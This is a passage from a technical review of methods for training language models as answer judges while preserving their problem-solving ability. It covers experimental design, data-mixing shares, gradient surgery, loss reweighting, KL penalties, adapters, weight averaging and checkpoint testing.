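The second version drifted 34 times as far from the starting model, and its programs became much shorter. Batjargal and Tomuro argue that one adapter can't handle such different outputs, because a comparison ends in a single letter while a solution is a whole program. A shorter trial fits this account, since the model scored 77.3% on HumanEval with a heavy weight on the extra tasks and a weak KL penalty, and 80.0% with a lighter weight and a stronger penalty.

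This is the clearest case of interference in a jointly trained model, but it is weak evidence that judging caused the interference. Repairs had 20 times the weight of comparisons in the loss, so the model was hardly trained to judge. The two versions differed by about 4 of 164 problems on HumanEval, with only one run of each. The second version also had more updates and was trained to imitate fixed text, including textbook solutions when none of the model's own programs had passed. Imitation caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

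The extra training also did not achieve its purpose. The starting model repaired 4 of 34 failed programs, and the final model repaired 3 of 36. If the two abilities competed, one should have improved at the expense of the other, but neither improved.

JudgeRLVR's mixed first stage may be another case, though it mostly reduced gains rather than causing losses. The evidence for mutual benefit is currently stronger. It comes from two laboratories and several models, and Critique-Coder improved even though judging took training time away from solving.

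### Interference without judging

Developers can avoid the question by training two copies of a model, one to solve problems and one to judge answers. *ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B. The model first judges its own attempts at a problem and tries to combine them into a better solution. When it combined a right attempt with a wrong one, 272 of 621 new solutions were correct. A problem becomes a candidate for training if combining attempts corrects a failed one. One copy then practises solving these problems, with a reward for the right answer, and the other practises judging the attempts, with a reward for the right verdict.

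After practice on three problems, one at a time, the solver's average on four mathematics tests rose from 53.2 to 55.0. Solving one more AIME problem accounts for nearly half of that gain. The judge's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.6% to 67.4%, or three more pairs out of 350. Cui and colleagues didn't train one model to do both tasks or test how well the judge solves problems, so these scores can't show whether the two tasks compete.

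In a side experiment, Cui and colleagues took the finished solver and trained it again on the first of its three problems. Its success on that problem rose from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16. On four related problems that it had mastered, its success fell from all 64 attempts to 23, and its MATH-500 score dropped by 2 points. The extra training involved no judging, yet the drop on this broader test was about as large as in Batjargal and Tomuro's experiment. A drop in solving after a developer adds judging data therefore does not by itself show that judging conflicts with solving, because more solving practice can have the same effect.

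### What a fair test needs

Adding judging examples to a fixed set of solving problems increases the total amount of training, while keeping the total fixed means removing some solving problems. No single comparison can hold both the total and the number of solving problems equal, so a fair test needs at least three versions of the same starting model.

| Version | Solving problems | Judging examples | Total |
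|---|---|---|---|
| Short solving | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Mixed | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Long solving | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The mixed and short versions have had the same solving practice. If the mixed version solves fewer problems than the short one, the added training did harm, and the long version shows whether extra solving practice would have done harm too. If the mixed version beats the short one but not the long one, training on judging helps, but not as much as extra solving practice would. If it beats both, judging is the better use of the extra training.

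Critique-Coder includes equivalents of the mixed and long versions. The mixed version did better, so it would presumably beat the short version too, unless the last fifth of the long version's solving practice was harmful. Batjargal and Tomuro include the short version and something like the mixed one, but not the long version, which would show the effect of the additional updates. URPO's closest comparison changes both the data and the source of the rewards.

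Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal compute, because a judgment can be much longer or shorter than a solution. The versions should therefore also match in the number of updates, the learning rate and, as far as possible, the number of tokens. The judging examples should come from the same 2,000 problems that the long version solves, as they do in Critique-Coder, because the mixed model might otherwise benefit from training on different problems. Most of the differences in these experiments are between 1 and 3 points, so each version needs several runs, and the tests used to choose a checkpoint should not count towards the final score.

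All three versions should also take a judging test. If the mixed model solves more problems than the long-solving version but judges no better, then judging practice has improved only its solving, and a developer who needs a judge would have no reason to prefer it.

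## How much other data to add, and other ways to protect solving ability

There is no established rule for how much non-judging data a judge needs. It made up about a fifth of the training data for CompassJudger-1 and RISE-Judge, and more than three quarters of the data in Libra-RM's supervised stage. None of their developers compared how different shares affect solving. The most systematic comparison of shares used a much smaller model that was not a judge.

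### Small shares of old data

Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, taught Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter model, to solve equations such as 24 = 1601c − 1605c. This training might weaken the model's language inference, its ability to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Reynolds mixed the two kinds of example in ratios from 1:1 to 15:1.

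| Share of language examples | Equations solved | Language inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 6.2% (15:1) | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 12.5% (7:1) | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 25% (3:1) | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 50% (1:1) | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| 100% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

A 6.2% share of language examples prevented the loss completely and barely reduced mathematics performance. But a model that guessed among the three labels would score about 33%, so a score of 16.5% probably means the model often wrote something other than a label. The language examples may mainly have kept the model answering with a label.

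This is weak evidence for judges. The model had little capacity, with 250 million parameters, and solved about 12% of the equations with every mixture, so the experiment could hardly reveal any harm to the new skill. Both tasks have very short answers, and Reynolds ran each mixture once. The language examples also came from the same dataset as the test, so the results don't cover abilities left out of the mixture. The smallest share, 6.2%, was about 26,000 language examples per pass, but the same share of RISE-Judge's 20,000 supervised examples would be only 1,250.

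A similar share gave less protection in a larger model. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base to reason on 579 of its own correct solutions, each shown about eight times, then trained it further on unrelated data. In some runs, the earlier solutions made up 6.25% of each batch during this further training. The table gives accuracy on 221 mathematics problems after two deliberately harsh stages of 20 updates at a high learning rate.

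| Further training | Before | Without old solutions | With 6.25% old solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | 95.4% | 59.3% | 91.5% |
| Puzzles with bare answers | 95.4% | 22.5% | 55.8% |

In a stage with a third of that learning rate, the same share of old solutions prevented nearly all of the loss. In training on the puzzles, old solutions prevented less than half of the loss. The puzzles resemble training on bare verdicts, because both reward a model for answering without reasoning. A model that had instead seen 4,480 solutions once each lost nothing in any of these stages, even without old solutions. The share needed to protect a judge's solving ability may therefore depend on how its starting model learned to reason, which a developer who downloads that model may not know.

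In reinforcement learning, adjusting the share may not be enough. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and chat in ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. More mathematics gave better mathematics scores, but even the model with 90% mathematics did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. They found that the updates for the two tasks often pointed in conflicting directions. Their remedy is to compute each task's gradient separately and, where the two conflict, remove the conflicting part:

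$$g_{\text{solve}} \leftarrow g_{\text{solve}} - \frac{g_{\text{solve}}\cdot g_{\text{judge}}}{\|g_{\text{judge}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{judge}} \qquad \text{if } g_{\text{solve}}\cdot g_{\text{judge}} < 0$$

and likewise for the other task. (The labels here are for a judge; Cai and colleagues worked with mathematics, chat and instruction following.) Applied separately to each module of the network, this raised average scores by 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model, compared with ordinary mixed training.

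### Examples and tokens

A share counted in examples can differ greatly from one counted in tokens. Suppose a training set has four judgments of 300 tokens for every solution of 3,000 tokens. Solutions make up 20% of the examples but

$$\frac{3{,}000}{4\times 300 + 3{,}000} = 71\%$$

of the tokens. If the loss counts every token equally, training is mostly solving practice. If it first averages over the tokens in each output, solving has a weight of 20%. To give solving 20% of the tokens, the developer would need 40 judgments per solution, and solutions would then be only 2.4% of the examples. Published proportions are therefore hard to compare unless the developers also give output lengths and the form of the loss.

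Under GRPO, the share of problems that affects training also depends on difficulty, because a problem has no effect when all the attempts at it get the same reward. With eight attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight right in 66% of cases. If its success rate falls to 80%, it will do so in only 17% of cases. Easy problems are therefore a useful safeguard, because they have little effect while the model's solving ability is intact and more once it starts to slip.

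### RECAP

A developer can also change the weight of each kind of data during training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, propose a method called RECAP, which mixes general data into reinforcement learning and adjusts the weights of the different losses as it goes. For each loss L_k, it compares the average over the last ten steps, μ_k, with the average over the ten steps before, μ̃_k. With σ_k as the typical fluctuation over all twenty steps, the loss gets the score

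$$s_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}$$

and, if there are K losses, the weight

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = 5$$

The first term of the score is above 1 when the loss is falling, and the second is large when the loss fluctuates. Training minimises the average of λ_k L_k, with all weights set to 1 until there are twenty steps of history. The aim is to shift training effort from what the model has already learned, such as the answer format, to what it is still learning.

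Phan and colleagues tested RECAP on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The reasoning data were questions about images, and the general data covered locating objects and reading text. In the table, LISA tests locating objects, OCRBench v2 tests reading text, and the other two tests require reasoning.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
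| Reasoning data only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Mixed data, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Mixed data, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

The comparison with equal weights is the ablation because it uses the same data and settings. Mixing alone restored the ability to locate objects but lost some of the gain in reasoning, while RECAP kept both. Phan and colleagues also tried windows of up to 25 steps, but they kept a window of ten steps because the longer ones delayed the reweighting until some losses had nearly stopped changing.

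It is unclear why RECAP works so well, because a temperature of T = 5 makes the weights nearly equal. Late in training, most losses were flat and the reasoning reward had a fluctuation term of about 0.3, so the formula would give that reward only 6% more weight than a perfectly stable loss. The weights can differ more early in training, but a gain of 4.8 points on MathVerse still seems large for such a small change in weighting, and it may partly reflect variation between runs.

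RECAP's formula can also give less weight to an ability that is getting worse. If the loss on solving problems rises from an average of 0.5 to 0.6, the formula's first term drops to 0.83, below the value of 1 for an unchanged loss. Solving then gets less weight unless fluctuations in the loss make up the difference. Someone training a judge might do better to raise the weight of solving whenever solving accuracy falls below its starting level. RECAP has not been tested on judges.

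### A stronger KL penalty

A KL penalty needs no extra data, only a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison. Euston's coefficient of 0.001 was low. In the objective given earlier, the divergence would have to reach 1,000 for the penalty to cancel the reward for a right verdict, compared with 20 at a coefficient of 0.05.

A stronger penalty can also prevent useful learning. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty of 0.01 when training on mixed data left the LISA result unchanged, slightly improved text reading, and lowered both reasoning scores by about 2 points. The penalty acts directly only on the training prompts, so a judge's developer could include ordinary problems among them and apply the penalty to the model's solutions as well as its judgments. This requires extra generation but no reference answers.

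There is no controlled evidence on judges. Cheng and colleagues propose testing a tighter penalty and mathematics practice next for Euston, but they haven't reported that experiment.

### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + UV, where U and V are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 32, training changes about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

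The main advantage of training a judge with an adapter is that the developer can remove the adapter and get the starting model back exactly. One set of weights can then serve as judge with the adapter and as solver without it. Being able to remove the adapter doesn't help if the judge has to solve problems while grading.

A model can still forget a great deal when only an adapter is trained. Batjargal and Tomuro's jointly trained model drifted far from its starting point even though they trained only an adapter. Sheikh took the model trained once on each solution, merged its reasoning adapter into the main weights, and trained a new adapter on the puzzles with bare answers. After 20 updates at the high learning rate, the model's accuracy fell from 95% to 13%.

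Sheikh also found that merging an old adapter and training a new one worked better than continuing to train the old one. After one pass through a set of everyday instructions, the model that had seen its solutions repeatedly scored 96.2% with a new adapter and 86.0% with the old one. A likely reason is that each update to UV scales with the size of U and V, which repeated training had enlarged. If a developer's starting model comes with a reasoning adapter, merging it before judge training would therefore probably help, though this experiment didn't involve judging either.

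The evidence on judges covers only how well they judge, not how well they solve problems. Cheng and colleagues reconstructed approximate fine-tuning results in which LoRA and a variant called DoRA improved judging about as much as training all the weights did.

### Averaging weights

After training, a developer can average the judge's weights with those of the starting model:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{start}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{judge}}$$

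This requires no further training, only tests at several values of λ. It can recover some solving ability by undoing part of the judge training, but it can't reach a better solution that lies off the line between the two models. In the earlier example with two weights, judge training moved the model from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Halfway between, at (0.25, 0.25), both losses are 0.125. Training on mixed data could reach (0, 1), where both losses are zero.

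In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the parameters of a scalar reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B with those of models fine-tuned from the same base on mathematics or code. Giving the mathematics model, MAmmoTH, 35% of the weight raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2% and on its code pairs from 78.9% to 84.1%, but lowered accuracy on difficult chat pairs from 47.6% to 44.7%. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers to GSM8K problems, the share of correct picks rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. Results were best when the added model had 20% to 50% of the weight.

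This supports the idea that mathematical skill helps a model judge answers, since the averaging added no judging data. It doesn't show whether a model trained to judge keeps its own ability to solve problems, because a scalar reward model doesn't write answers.

Studies of other kinds of model disagree about how well averaging works. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) uses it to balance clinical knowledge against instruction following, testing the mixing weight λ in steps of 0.1 on both. But *ReasonAny* (2026) reports that merging a reasoning model with a specialist typically damages both abilities, and *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports that reasoning ability appears abruptly as the proportions change. A developer should therefore test several values of λ instead of assuming that an equal average keeps half of each skill.

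### Keeping a text-generation loss

A scalar reward model starts with a new output layer whose weights are random. Early in training, that layer can send misleading updates into the rest of the network and distort what it has learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-output layer alongside the new one and train both:

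$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here y_c is the preferred answer, so the network has to remain able to write good answers as well as score them. α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The text loss matters even with such a small α, because log π is summed over all the tokens in an answer. If a 200-token answer has an average log-probability of −1 per token, the text loss is about 20 and contributes 0.2 to the total, compared with a reward loss of 0.69 for a reward model that can't yet tell the answers apart.

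The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B with 8,000 training pairs. The last two columns show accuracy on tests unlike the training data.

| Reward model | Familiar kind of data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output layer trained | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| Ordinary training | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |

Ordinary training helped on familiar data but lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a set of preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With the text loss, the model improved on all three test sets. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was still higher with the text loss (79.8%) than without it (73.4%). At that size, applying the text loss to ordinary web pages, books and papers worked about as well as applying it to preferred answers, but it worked less well with 40,000 pairs.

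The method uses the same training pairs, so it needs no new data. Yang and colleagues kept a layer that can write text but didn't test whether it could still solve problems, so their evidence covers only judging. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also explores training a reward model and a text generator on one shared network. For a generative judge, the closest equivalent is the extra loss on correct solutions in *Generative Verifiers*.

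### Accepting the loss

Cheng and colleagues count any run that improves judging but lowers AIME scores as a failure. That is too strict for a model that will only grade. Their pilot lost 29 points on AIME and still judged better than its starting model. If its verdicts had been good enough, the AIME loss wouldn't have mattered for grading.

A separate solver can make up for solving ability the judge has lost. The starting model is an obvious choice, since the developer already has it. Using a separate solver can also save computation. If a solution takes 3,000 tokens and a comparison takes 300, solving a problem once and comparing eight candidate answers with the result takes 5,400 tokens, while a judge that solves the problem again for each candidate needs 26,400. However, a wrong reference solution will mislead the judge about every candidate, so the solver should attempt hard problems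 several times and pass on only answers that recur.

Like any reference, this works best for problems with short final answers. A model used only for grading still has to follow grading instructions, so a large drop on IFEval is harder to accept than one on AIME.

### Testing during training

A developer who does want to keep solving ability should test it throughout training, because judging scores can rise while it collapses. The following procedure would catch most of the problems described so far:

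1. Test the exact starting model first, with the same questions, prompts, sampling settings and length limit as in later tests. Yu and colleagues lacked this baseline.
2. Include easy and hard problems, an instruction-following test and a judging test. To detect a loss of 3 points, use about 670 questions. This assumes that the two models differ on 15% of them and that the loss should be at least two standard errors.
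3. Test often at the start. Reynolds's model fell from 81% to below 40% in the first 1,000 of about 4,600 steps, and Sheikh's harshest stages took only 20. For a reinforcement learning run of 200 steps, a test every 20 is reasonable.
4. Decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and choose the checkpoint on different questions from those used for the final score.
5. Count right, wrong, truncated and unparseable answers separately.

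The last step matters because the same drop in accuracy can have different causes. In this invented example, three judges each get ten fewer answers right in 100 attempts than the starting model does.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Truncated | Unparseable | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 15 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Judge A | 60 | 25 | 12 | 3 | Look for mistakes in the reasoning |
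| Judge B | 60 | 13 | 24 | 3 | Retest with a higher length limit |
| Judge C | 60 | 13 | 12 | 15 | Have a person read the answers |

For a reasoning model, the developer should also test once with the reasoning block already opened, so that the model can't skip it. Sheikh found that after the harsh stage on everyday instructions, the model that had seen repeated solutions was 10 points behind the other when both answered freely, but 35 points behind when both had to reason first. The free-answer test hid most of the damage because neither model reasoned any more when answering freely.

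If solving has declined, a little repair training is worth trying before restarting the whole training run. Five updates on worked solutions closed 98% of that 35-point gap. Twenty updates on reasoning about everyday requests, with almost no mathematics, worked equally well, so the model had evidently not lost its mathematical knowledge. The model's judging needs to be tested again after the repair, which could undo some of what it learned about grading.
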